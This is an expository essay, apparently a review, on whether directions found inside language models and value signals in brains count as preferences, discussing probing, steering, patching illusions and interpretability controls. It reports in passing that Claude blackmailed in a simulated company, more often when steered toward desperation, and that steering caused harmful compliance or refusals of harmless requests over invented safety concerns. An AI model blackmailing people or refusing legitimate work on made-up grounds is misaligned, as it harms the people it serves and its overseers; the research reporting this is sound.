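Gemma predictably picked cruel tasks when playing a character who loves cruelty, and the direction that Gilg and colleagues had fitted to the Assistant's choices gave high scores to what the villain likes. Gemma could instead have kept scoring harmful tasks as bad and played the villain by picking whatever had the lowest score, like the minimiser that takes chocolate because it has the lowest reward. The difference would then have stayed negative. No record of choices can distinguish a maximiser from a minimiser, so looking inside the network provided evidence that choices alone could not. That evidence still depends on an assumption about labels, since a high score means "good" only because the researchers fitted the probe to an agent they took to be choosing what it liked.

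The sign flipped cleanly only in Gemma at the end of the reply. In Gemma at the end of the user's request, and in Qwen at both points, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank but didn't reverse. The encoder's gap shrank too, so some of the change probably comes from the wording of the persona prompt. Because the reply was already in the text when the score was taken, a positive score could mean that the reply suits the character, not that the character likes the task.

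### Steering the choice

If the preference vector plays a part in choosing, adding it to the activations for one option should make the model pick that option. While the model read a pair of tasks, Gilg and colleagues changed the activations x at every token of one task to

x + cN·w/‖w‖

and subtracted the same amount at every token of the other task. N is the average length of an activation list at that layer, so c = 0.06 means a push of 6% of the usual length. With desserts, they would add the vector to the words "chocolate ice cream" and subtract it from "vanilla ice cream".

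The researchers tested 150 pairs of tasks in both orders, steering at layer 23 of Gemma's 62 layers. When the steering strength c went from −0.06 to +0.06, the chance that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 1% to about 99%. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other wasn't. A push of the same size in a random direction had no effect, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the result. The researchers chose the limit of 0.06 after seeing the results, partly because stronger pushes made the model's writing less coherent. The exact endpoints therefore deserve less weight than the size of the change.

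Steering only one task had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, pushing one down reliably made the model avoid it, but pushing one up made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most harmless tasks highly, leaving little room for an increase.

The earlier report had found a much weaker effect, a shift of about 17 percentage points on pairs where the model was undecided. It used a probe from layer 31, close to where probes predict utilities best. Gilg and colleagues later found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26. The model has probably largely finished comparing the tasks by layer 31, so the signal there can still be read but no longer has much influence. A researcher who had tested only the layer where probes predict best would have concluded that the vector had little effect.

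The vector affects more than choices between tasks. Adding it throughout the text raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made the model refuse harmless requests over invented safety concerns. Both results are consistent with the vector representing how attractive a task is. But adding the vector at high strength sometimes made Gemma turn down ordinary work as beneath it, which would be unexpected if the vector made every task more attractive.

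A direction that predicts and steers a model's output need not be evaluative. In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to predict how strongly written language favours one word order over another, as in "men and women" over "women and men". Steering Qwen3-4B along the resulting direction changed the probabilities it gave to the two orders. This preference, as linguists call it, is a habit of wording, and nothing suggests that the model regards one order as better. The case for calling Gilg and colleagues' vector evaluative therefore depends heavily on the cheese prompts and the personas.

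### Where the method fell short

Steering barely changed choices in the pilot on the larger Qwen model, and neither another layer nor a stronger push helped. Gilg and colleagues tried six layers, and at the one where the probe worked best, they made the push up to 40 times stronger. The shift in choices stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 and didn't grow steadily with the strength of the push. Steering may have had little effect because Qwen routes each token through only some of its components.

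Other directions in Gemma also track choices. Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from the recorded activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated the process. Each new probe was orthogonal to the earlier ones, so it used no information along their directions. The later probes predicted utilities on familiar topics almost as well as the original. On topics left out of the fit, accuracy collapsed after the first removal, so only the original vector seems to capture something general about the Assistant's tastes. Yet the second direction predicted the utilities of various personas nearly as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. Gilg and colleagues don't claim to have found the only representation of preference in Gemma, and these results wouldn't support that claim.

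When Gilg and colleagues deleted the vector while Gemma was running, the model made the same choice as before in 98–99% of pairs. Deleting a random direction changed more choices, with agreement between 75% and 96%. They suggest that the computation is spread over many directions, so the model can manage without this one, or that one direction out of 5,376 may be too little to remove. The random deletions are evidence against the second explanation, since they removed just as little and changed more choices. The fox neurons in the fly are a close parallel, since activating them makes a taste attractive but silencing them leaves the fly's usual preference for sugar mostly intact.

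A further limit is that probes did not transfer between the Assistant and a persona trained into the model instead of described in a prompt. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen, which means continuing its training on new examples, until it behaved like a sadist and chose the harmful task in 78% of test pairs. The Assistant's probe then had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and a probe fitted to the sadist had a correlation of 0.05 with the Assistant's utilities. Between personas created by prompts in Gemma, these correlations are usually 0.4 to 0.7.

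Fine-tuning may have built a separate set of preferences, or a large model may keep its personas further apart than a small one does. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the prompted personas were tested in Gemma and the sadist in Qwen. Fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to be the problem, because in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted to the ordinary model predicted the choices of eleven fine-tuned characters better than the ordinary model's own utilities did.

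### Whose preference is it?

Gemma's preferences depend on the character it is playing. It prefers helpful tasks as the Assistant, its default character, and harmful ones as Damien Kross. The preference vector might therefore represent the Assistant's preferences, those of whichever character is active, or those of some agent behind all the characters.

If the Assistant's probe represented only the Assistant's tastes, it would predict another persona's choices no better than the Assistant's own utilities do. Those utilities have a correlation of −0.15 with the evil persona's choices, while the probe reached +0.24 on activations recorded as Gemma played that persona. The probe also beat the Assistant's utilities for the five other personas, including a mathematician and a slacker who avoids all effort. The same was true for every pair of personas the researchers used to fit and test the probe.

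A correlation of 0.24 is still weak and accounts for only about 6% of the variation in utilities. The earlier report tested the same character with a slightly different layer, token and set of tasks, and found a correlation of −0.16. Gilg and colleagues' claims have also become more cautious. An earlier abstract of their paper described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas", while the current one says that some preference information transfers.

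Some AI researchers favour the idea that an underlying agent, which they call the "Shoggoth" after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, plays every persona. If that agent had stable tastes of its own, the predictions of probes fitted to different personas might all lean towards those tastes. Gilg and colleagues tested one version of this idea, in which the agent's tastes resemble the Assistant's. They found that each probe's errors leaned towards the persona it had been fitted to. After allowing for that, the predictions resembled the mathematician's tastes slightly more than the Assistant's. This is evidence against an underlying agent with tastes like the Assistant's, but the test could have missed an agent with quite different tastes, or with tastes that a linear probe can't detect.

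Steering supports the view that the vector plays the same role for whichever persona is active. Across six personas, steering raised the average chance of choosing the steered task from about 5% to about 95%. In open conversation, adding the vector made the evil persona more evil, while the Assistant stayed at the bottom of the scale for evil. Gilg and colleagues could also make the evil persona choose a helpful task, contrary to its prompt, by adding the vector to that task's words. This counts against the possibility that the vector only strengthens obedience to the persona prompt, which could otherwise explain the conversation results.

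In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) compared activations for passages about pleasant and unpleasant states of mind, such as contentment and dread, to get a direction for valence. A model then wrote short passages about two meaningless "zones" and reread them while the researchers added the valence direction only during the parts about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in. In five of seven models, more positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, even though the text was the same.

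The effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit. The push also changed the model's predictions about a third person who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser infer that the model represents the good feeling as a property of the zone, not as a memory of how its own visit felt. For the ice-cream agent, the equivalent would be a note that reads "the chocolate is good", which anyone choosing a flavour could use. Such a note is close to a belief about ice cream, and it's unclear whether it counts as the agent's own liking for it.

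Training seems to connect such signals to choice. Berg and Kaiser found almost no effect in a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. In the model family they tracked, the effect emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a training stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers. However, according to the earlier report on the preference vector, a probe on base Gemma could already predict the trained model's utilities on new topics, with a correlation of 0.63. One explanation in that report is that a base model learns to represent what each character in a text would value, and later training reuses this for the Assistant. Another is that the base model represents only descriptive features that happen to correlate with value.

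On the present evidence, several of the model's characters use the same vector, but the ranking it carries depends on which character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues argue that personas are better candidates for welfare than models, because a being for whom things can go well or badly seems to need broadly consistent preferences.

### Emotions, truth and a single scale of value

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic started from emotions instead of choices. For *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about particular emotions, and used differences between the average activations to find 171 directions for emotions such as curiosity and desperation. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the directions tracked the emotional tone of a conversation and changed the model's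 behavior. In a simulated company, Claude resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" direction and weakening the "calm" one raised this to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero. Berg and Kaiser say the directions also predicted and influenced the model's preferences.

When researchers derive a direction from stories about desperation, they have a label for it from the start but still need to test whether it affects choice. A direction fitted to choices predicts them by design, so the remaining task is to find out what it represents.

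Goldenberg and Gross think that Sofroniew and colleagues found concepts of emotions rather than emotional states. Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, whereas Claude's "fear" direction changes what the model writes without reorganising how it processes information. They also note that human emotions don't have consistent signatures in the brain, so a single stable direction looks more like knowledge of the word than an emotional state. These are reasonable objections to calling the directions emotions, but they matter less for preferences. Liking chocolate doesn't have to narrow attention, and a signal that reliably makes an agent choose chocolate is relevant to its preferences whether or not the signal is an emotion.

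In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue that models judge many different things on one scale. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the axis along which its activations varied most. Positions on this axis correlated at 0.89 with the model's verdicts. They also correlated at 0.995 with positions on the axis that separates true statements from false ones in a task about alphabetical order. Lu and colleagues call it the valence-assent axis, because it covers both what is good and what is true, and they found a similar one in all eight models they tested.

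Steering along the axis changed the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on its choice between "apple" and "banana", the closest any of these experiments comes to chocolate against vanilla. The axis could still be related to ordinary tastes, because Lu and colleagues added the direction to all the tokens alike. If that makes everything seem better, it gives neither fruit an advantage. Gilg and colleagues pushed one option up and the other down, but nobody seems to have tried that with this axis and two fruits.

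The overlap between good and true also makes the preference vector harder to interpret. The vector scores true statements well above false ones in both Gemma and Qwen, which may be because the Assistant prefers saying true things. Or the vector may partly measure agreement, in which case a high score for chocolate could reflect agreement more than desire. In Gemma, false statements scored above true ones when the prompt described a compulsive liar, but both explanations predict this reversal.

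It isn't clear that all these directions represent the same thing. Gemma-3-27B, whose choices the preference vector controls almost completely, was one of the two models in which Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect of hidden valence. The experiments differ in many ways, so this is only a hint that a direction for pleasant feelings can differ from a direction for preferred tasks.

### What the work required

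Gilg designed and ran all the experiments on the preference vector using rented graphics processors, with advice from a supervisor and two other co-authors. The main method is linear regression, and the parts that take skill are writing code to record and change activations and thinking of controls. Other AI models did much of the routine work, such as sorting tasks into topics and judging whether steered replies made sense. Mini and colleagues used a maze network that others had already trained.

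This method requires access to a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the network processes its input. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models such as Gemma, Qwen and Llama. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so only researchers with internal access can search Claude for emotions in this way.

Intervening on a network is far easier than intervening on a brain. An electrode in a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex stimulates the cells for both juices at once, so Ballesta and colleagues needed an indirect argument about ranges of value to predict what would happen. In a network, Gilg and colleagues could add a signal to one option, subtract it from the other, and repeat the test with a random direction of the same size. Kuwabara and colleagues had to check whether their virus had spread into areas that process smell, whereas an edit to layer 23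 changes only that layer and whatever depends on it. Berg and Kaiser could have a model reread an identical text with one hidden difference, which no experimenter can do with a mouse.

Finding the right place to intervene is not much easier in a neural network than in a brain. Neuroscientists could record single cells that each tracked something fairly simple, such as the value of one juice. In Gemma, the signal is a weighted sum of 5,376 numbers, none of which needs to represent anything by itself. Gilg and colleagues could find the weights only because they had first measured the model's choices.

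## When does a signal that tracks a preference count as the preference?

Suppose a researcher finds a signal inside the ice-cream agent that is high when the agent is about to take chocolate and low when it is about to take vanilla. Suppose also that raising the signal makes the agent take chocolate more often. Gemma's preference vector and the value signals in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex come close to this description. Before calling such a signal the agent's preference, the researcher has to rule out several other explanations. The signal's accuracy may come from a flaw in the test. The signal may track something that merely accompanies wanting chocolate. The intervention may work through a route the agent never normally uses. The signal may also be a belief about the chocolate rather than a liking for it.

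### A probe that mostly measured the order of the options

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects a striking result that Kirin had obtained. A looped transformer is a language model that passes each token through the same layers several times, here four. Kirin took pairs of replies to the same request, each labeled with the reply a person had preferred, and tried to predict the person's choice from the model's activations. The preferences were therefore people's, not the model's.

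In the first version of the paper, a small neural network called the evaluator picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time, and a linear probe did so 84.5% of the time. In the third version, from November 2026, the figures are 64.7% and 61.5%. Guessing would give 50%, and always picking the longer reply gives about 52%, so the activations carry only a little information about what people prefer.

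The evaluator's original score was so high because the test always showed it the preferred reply first. When Kirin repeated that test, the evaluator scored 94.9%, but with the order reversed it scored 19.2%. In about three-quarters of pairs, it picked the first reply whichever one that was, much like the agent that always takes the left-hand tub. To separate the two influences, write s(c, r) for the evaluator's score when the chosen reply comes first and the rejected one second, where a positive score favours the first reply. The effect of content is then

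½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

and the effect of order is

½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)].

If the two scores are 1.5 and 1.0, for example, the effect of content is 0.25 and the effect of order is 1.25. The evaluator slightly favours the correct reply, but the effect of order is five times as large. The corrected figure of 64.7% is the share of pairs in which the effect of content is positive. The first version included a check for order, which found that swapping the replies moved the scores in opposite directions. That check could not detect the problem because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

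The linear probe's score had a different flaw. Kirin made two rows of data from each pair, the second with all the signs reversed, then split the rows rather than the pairs between fitting and testing. A linear probe that gets one row right also gets its mirror image right, so the fitting data contained the answers to much of the test. The second version fixed this but cut off the ends of long conversations, which is where the two replies differ. This made the two inputs identical in 649 of the 8,000 test pairs, and the scoring rule counted all of these pairs as errors. The second version's figure of 56.5% was therefore four to five points too low.

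Kirin has also withdrawn the evidence for a claim about how the model stores preferences. The first version concluded that it stores a comparison between the replies and not a value for each. But a linear probe can't distinguish these possibilities, because

w·(x_A − x_B) = w·x_A − w·x_B.

Fitting a linear probe to the difference between two replies is equivalent to scoring each reply separately and subtracting. Kirin compared two nonlinear networks, one that saw both replies together and one that scored them separately. The first did better by 0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 1.4), which does not settle whether seeing the replies together helps.

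*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a further control, which is to repeat the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the network. If a probe for chocolate preference works equally well on the copy, it has not found anything that the network learned. In a language model with random weights, a probe could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. The paper's title refers to a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the photographs.

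### Could a brain choose without storing values?

Even a probe that passes all these tests may have found something that only accompanies value. Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that neuroscientists have not ruled this out for the brain. They define value as a number that a brain assigns to each option on a single common scale, regardless of what else is on offer. Cells whose firing goes up with value are easy to find, but an agent can choose sensibly without computing any such number.

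An agent could use a heuristic, or rule of thumb. For example, it could compare two desserts on the feature it cares about most, and move on to the next feature only if there is no clear winner. Or it could learn a policy directly. In a design called actor-critic, one part of a program, the critic, predicts how much reward the current situation will bring, and another part, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than predicted. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough training, the actor's tendencies to take them might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always makes a best choice, but you can't tell from these numbers that the second action beats the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third. Partway through training, the tendencies might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2, and a neuron that encoded them would look a lot like a value neuron.

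Honeybee swarms show how a signal can track value even when no part of the system computes that value. Possible nest sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size and exposure to wind. A scout checks only three or four of them, not very accurately, and advertises the site if it seems good enough. Scouts for different sites then compete for followers until one site wins. A scientist who recorded the scouts' signals would find that they correlate with site quality, although no bee has worked out what any site is worth.

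Hayden and Niv also cite an experiment in which people behaved like policy learners. They learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two other options lost less often. Later they were asked to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing option. They tended to pick the losing option, which had been the right choice in its own pair. Someone who had stored a value for each option would have picked the winning one.

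An early study found that brain cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think this looks more like the result of a comparison than a value used to make one. They acknowledge that other studies found more stable responses, and that cells may simply adapt to the range of rewards on offer. More recent recordings suggest that both kinds of signal exist. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, people with electrodes in their brains for epilepsy treatment said how much they valued various snacks. Some sites in the orbitofrontal cortex tracked the value of the current snack, while the values of earlier snacks influenced signals at other sites.

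Defenders of the value theory rely mainly on causal evidence. Ballesta and colleagues, for example, biased or disrupted monkeys' choices with electric currents. Kuwabara and colleagues also report that random fluctuations in the firing of orbitofrontal cells correlate with variation in the monkey's choices. These results are good evidence that the signals aren't just side effects, such as excitement about the coming juice.

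The stimulation result is weaker evidence that the signals are values. If a group of cells stored a learned tendency to take apple juice, stimulating them would also make the monkey take apple juice more often. The strongest result for defenders of the value interpretation is that stimulation shifts choices toward the juice with the wider range of values, which they predicted from how value cells adapt. Learned tendencies could produce the same result only if they adapted to the range in the same way.

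Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, propose that the orbitofrontal cortex holds a map of the current task, in which value is one feature among several. In one of their experiments, rats smelled two repeating sequences of odours that shared a middle section. Cells in the region distinguished the sequences even in that section, where the odours and rewards were the same, so they can't have been tracking only value. Rats normally change their choices after eating a lot of one kind of food pellet. Silencing the lateral part of the region disrupted that adjustment, though it had left practised rats' ordinary choices unchanged. On this account, the region helps rats work out what a food is worth when circumstances change, and a familiar preference can persist without it.

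Hayden and Niv suggest a more demanding test. If cells encode value, their response to two symbols that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should match their response to a different symbol that promises 0.2 ml. As of 2021, they knew of no experiment that had tested this. They would also like to see a value signal stay constant when a preference changes for reasons unrelated to value, for instance because the animal has seen one option more often. But they admit that scientists infer value from choices, so if a signal and the choices diverged, nobody could tell which reflected the value.

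This second test makes sense for value but not for preference. If an agent came to favour chocolate merely through familiarity, a signal that rose with that change would fail as a measure of economic value but would still track the agent's preference correctly. Hayden and Niv give a strong argument against assuming that the brain contains a common currency, but it does not settle whether a learned tendency to take chocolate counts as a preference.

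### When an intervention takes a different route

Changing a signal can produce the expected choice even if the agent never uses that signal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have activations h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Suppose x is how strongly an agent leans towards chocolate. Only the third unit passes x to the output. The first varies with x but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero.

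A researcher can patch a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 by copying only the activations along a single direction, rather than whole units.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, patched along the third unit | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, patched along the first two units equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches give an output of 5. In the last row, the patch raises the sum of the first two activations from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each. This activates the second unit, which changes the output. The patched direction correlates with the agent's leaning because of the first unit and affects the output because of the second, though neither unit has any role in the network's normal behaviour.

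The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives some milk to someone. The right answer is "Mary", which the model finds partly from the order of the names. Earlier research had found one component of the model unimportant for this task, and Makelov and colleagues searched that component for a direction that carried the name-order information. Patching along the direction they found cut the right name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7% on average. When they removed the portion of the direction that cannot affect the output, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole component, which should have included any real signal, slightly increased the lead.

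A direction in the main stream of activations that runs from layer to layer passed the same tests. Its effect was 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average, and was still 127.5% without the portion that later parts of the model could not read. The direction was also similar to the one that those later parts respond to most. So the method can find a real signal, but a change in the output is not enough to show that it has.

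Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects genuine signals. In the tiny network, they split the direction of the third unit, which carries x, into a part that can affect the output and a part that can't. Patching with only the first part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction looks like an illusion. But the patch gives 1.8 only if that part is left at its reduced length. If we rescale it to full length, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, the patch gives 5. The same test on the misleading direction also gives 5, so the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in a network this small.

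Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. They regard these effects as an ordinary part of how networks spread information across units, and Makelov and colleagues concede that the roles of the directions in the tiny network depend on how one describes it. Wu and colleagues also point out that the suspicious patch in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a partial shift from one of them is still significant. Neither side disputes that a patch can push a network into states it doesn't normally enter. Anyone who steers a preference should therefore check whether the push is larger than the signal's natural variation.

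### The best place to intervene

The place where a model carries information may not be the best place to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts learned by GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by adding noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of", until the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations a few layers at a time. If the right answer came back, those layers carried the fact.

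They also edited the model's weights to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine different layers. The correlation between a fact being located at layer 6 and an edit there succeeding was slightly negative, at −0.13, though it should be positive if facts are easiest to change where the model stores them. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location of the fact raised this only to 94.8%.

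Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so, so an edit to another layer can override what the model has stored. Makelov and colleagues propose, more specifically, that such an edit can work by activating a dormant route, whether or not the edited layer stores the fact. In either case, the layer where steering works best may not be the layer that stores the preference. In Gilg and colleagues' work, probes for preferences and steering also worked best at different layers. Preferences may not behave like facts about cities, though, and Hase and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for larger models.

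### One network, thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a mechanism has only one correct explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An agent that followed this rule when buying ice cream would buy only when exactly one of chocolate and vanilla was available. It could check whether either flavour was available and then whether both were, or it could check for chocolate without vanilla and then for vanilla without chocolate. Both methods would lead to the same purchases through different intermediate steps.

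The network was small enough to examine every part of it. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, meaning subsets of the units and connections, that each computed the answer perfectly on its own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing the activations had exactly the effect that one of the algorithms predicted. They found 159 such places, including perfect matches for both algorithms.

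The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five. Preferring the simplest interpretation still left more than one. Training a network on several tasks at once lowered the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity. Modern language models do many tasks, so the problem might be smaller in them, but nobody can search them exhaustively to find out.

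Later work has mostly made the problem look worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a researcher can match any network to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper reports a perfect match on a language task for a model with random weights. Limiting the translation to linear functions avoids this result, which is one advantage of linear probes, but it helps only if networks store the relevant information linearly. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make when they analyse a circuit, and concluded that the evidence for a circuit doesn't survive reasonable changes to them. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers still often can't tell whether a computation they have found is sufficient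 or one of several that work together.

One response is that we shouldn't look for a single true explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that there is no uniquely correct way to divide a network into parts, and that we should judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention. Joshi and colleagues answer that passing a test supports a broader conclusion only if we can rule out other mechanisms that would pass the same test but fail in the cases that matter. Suppose an agent's choices between two tubs of ice cream fit both a taste for chocolate and a taste for brown food. Either explanation predicts what it will choose from the same two tubs, but they give different predictions for white chocolate.

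The remedy depends on why there are several explanations. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, if many probes fit the same data, researchers should restrict the kinds of probe they allow. If the network has several routes that could each produce the behaviour, they need more targeted interventions. Gemma may have several such routes, since directions at right angles to the preference vector also predict its choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports that in rats and monkeys, too, cells in regions outside the orbitofrontal cortex represent value, and that manipulating some of these regions affects decisions.

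### Which part is the preference?

Suppose all these problems are solved, and the researcher knows exactly what every part of the ice-cream agent does. The agent stores two numbers for each tub, multiplies them, and takes the tub with the higher product.

| | Chocolate | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second number | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.40 |

If the first number is how much the agent likes the flavour and the second is how likely it thinks the tub is to contain any, then the agent prefers chocolate but suspects it may have run out. If we swap the labels, it prefers vanilla and takes chocolate only because it thinks the vanilla has probably run out. The calculation is the same in both cases, so we can't learn which interpretation is right by studying the calculation in more detail.

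Armstrong makes this argument with a diagram of an agent in which beliefs and preferences both feed into a module that selects actions. We can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the rest of the diagram. We can also redraw the boundaries so that the belief and preference modules only pass information along and the action selector does everything else. That version is simpler because we don't have to say exactly where each module begins and ends. It is essentially the rule-follower from the proof about Occam's razor.

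To choose between labels, Armstrong adds assumptions about beliefs and preferences, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. A researcher could apply this assumption by showing the agent that both tubs are full. If the second number for chocolate jumps from 0.5 to 1.0 and the first stays at 0.9, the second is probably the belief. The assumption can be wrong, since seeing a full tub might make the agent want chocolate more, but several such assumptions together would leave few plausible ways to assign the labels. Armstrong doesn't know whether a handful would be enough for people, or whether our beliefs, preferences and biases are too entangled to separate even with many examples.

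A reader of Armstrong's essay raised the more basic objection that an agent may have no part to label as its preferences. Its preferences might instead be some function of its mechanism's parameters that only observers compute. Gilg and colleagues' predicted utility, w·x + b, could be such a function. They calculate it from Gemma's activations, and steering shows that moving the activations along w changes the model's choices, but not that any part of Gemma calculates that sum. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but thought they might still be a natural way to divide it up once we have defined them well.

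Another reader was more optimistic, because programs with reusable modules are shorter than programs full of repeated code. In a description of a hockey game, for example, it helps to separate what each team wants from how it plays, because only the location of each team's target goal changes when the teams switch ends. If the idea of a preference is this useful to us, a learning system might develop something similar. Armstrong replied that the division that makes a program shortest probably isn't the one that separates preferences from everything else, but he accepted that the question was worth investigating empirically.

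To help decide whether a signal is the preference itself, researchers could change the one number they suspect is the agent's taste for chocolate and see whether the agent walks further for chocolate, gives up more vanilla for it and orders it for tomorrow. If a single change has all these effects, and the agent's estimate of what is in the tubs stays the same, calling the number a preference explains several behaviours with one variable. If each behaviour needs a separate change, the preference may exist only in observers' descriptions of the agent.

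### The same methods on a known machine

All of this assumes that researchers can work out the mechanism. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested how well popular neuroscience techniques do this by applying them to a classic computer chip. A chip is complex, but engineers understand it at every level, and experimenters can manipulate it however they like. According to *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on single cells, the techniques did not produce a satisfying explanation of how the chip processes information.

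A part can be essential to a behaviour without representing anything about it. Cutting an ice-cream machine's power cable stops it from serving chocolate, but the cable holds no information about flavours. A brain isn't organised like a chip, so techniques that fail on a chip may do better on a brain. Still, the chip experiment shows that having large amounts of data and complete freedom to intervene, as researchers do with neural networks, doesn't guarantee understanding.

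### What evidence would justify the claim?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. They want researchers to list those assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if they were false. For the claim that a signal is an agent's preference for chocolate over vanilla, a convincing case would include most of the following:

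1. The signal predicts choices that the researcher didn't use to find it, with the tubs in both orders. It does better than simple rules and better than the same analysis of a randomised network.
2. It changes when the agent's liking for chocolate changes and the chocolate stays the same, as after a large meal. It doesn't change when only the colour of the tub does.
3. Raising and lowering it within its normal range shifts choices in the expected directions, and equally large changes to other signals don't.
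4. The shift remains after the researcher removes any part of the change that can't affect the output through the agent's normal route.
5. Suppressing it weakens the preference but leaves the agent able to recognise both flavours, a test like the one for the fox neurons in flies. If the preference survives, as it largely did in both the flies and Gemma, the researcher looks for other signals that can do the same job.
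6. It stays the same when the agent learns that a tub is full or empty, which a belief about the tub would not.
7. The same signal explains other behaviour that a taste for chocolate should affect, such as how much vanilla the agent will give up for it.
8. If the claim is that the signal measures value on a common scale, two small portions together produce the same signal as one large portion of the same total size.

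## Which predictions does each kind of knowledge support?

A record of the ice-cream agent's past choices is usually enough to predict its choices in familiar conditions, such as which flavour it will take tomorrow from the same two tubs. The record is a weaker guide to its choices in new conditions, such as in a shop it has never visited. It can lead to a wrong prediction once the agent itself has changed, for example when it has a cold.

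### Predicting more of the same

An agent that took chocolate on 73 of the last 100 days will probably take it on about 73 of the next 100, whether it stores values, follows a rule or wants to please the observer. The ambiguity about its reward function doesn't affect this prediction, because every pair of planner and reward function that fits its policy predicts the same choices. The researcher only has to assume that nothing relevant changes during those 100 days.

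Internal signals are more useful when there are no choices to extrapolate from. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013) recorded brain responses while people were not choosing anything. They fitted a model relating these responses to people's choices between foods, then used it to predict choices between new items and choices by new groups of people. They claim only that the predictions were accurate enough to show that the approach is feasible. An ice-cream company could in principle use the method to guess how a flavour will sell before anyone can buy it. It would still need some people's choices between some flavours, to learn which brain responses go with choosing. The probes that predicted language models' choices on unfamiliar topics also had to be fitted to some choices first.

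Brain scans can be a weak guide even to simple choices. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) used patterns of brain activity to predict which of two food packages people would choose. Their best accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the regions that predicted choices processes visual information, so the scans may partly have shown what a package looked like, not how much the person liked it. For the agent with the 73% record, always guessing chocolate would be right more often than 61.2% of the time.

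### Reading a plan or running a simulation

If the agent is a computer program, a researcher can also run a copy of it in a simulated environment and watch what it does. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared this black-box method with reading the agent's internal state.

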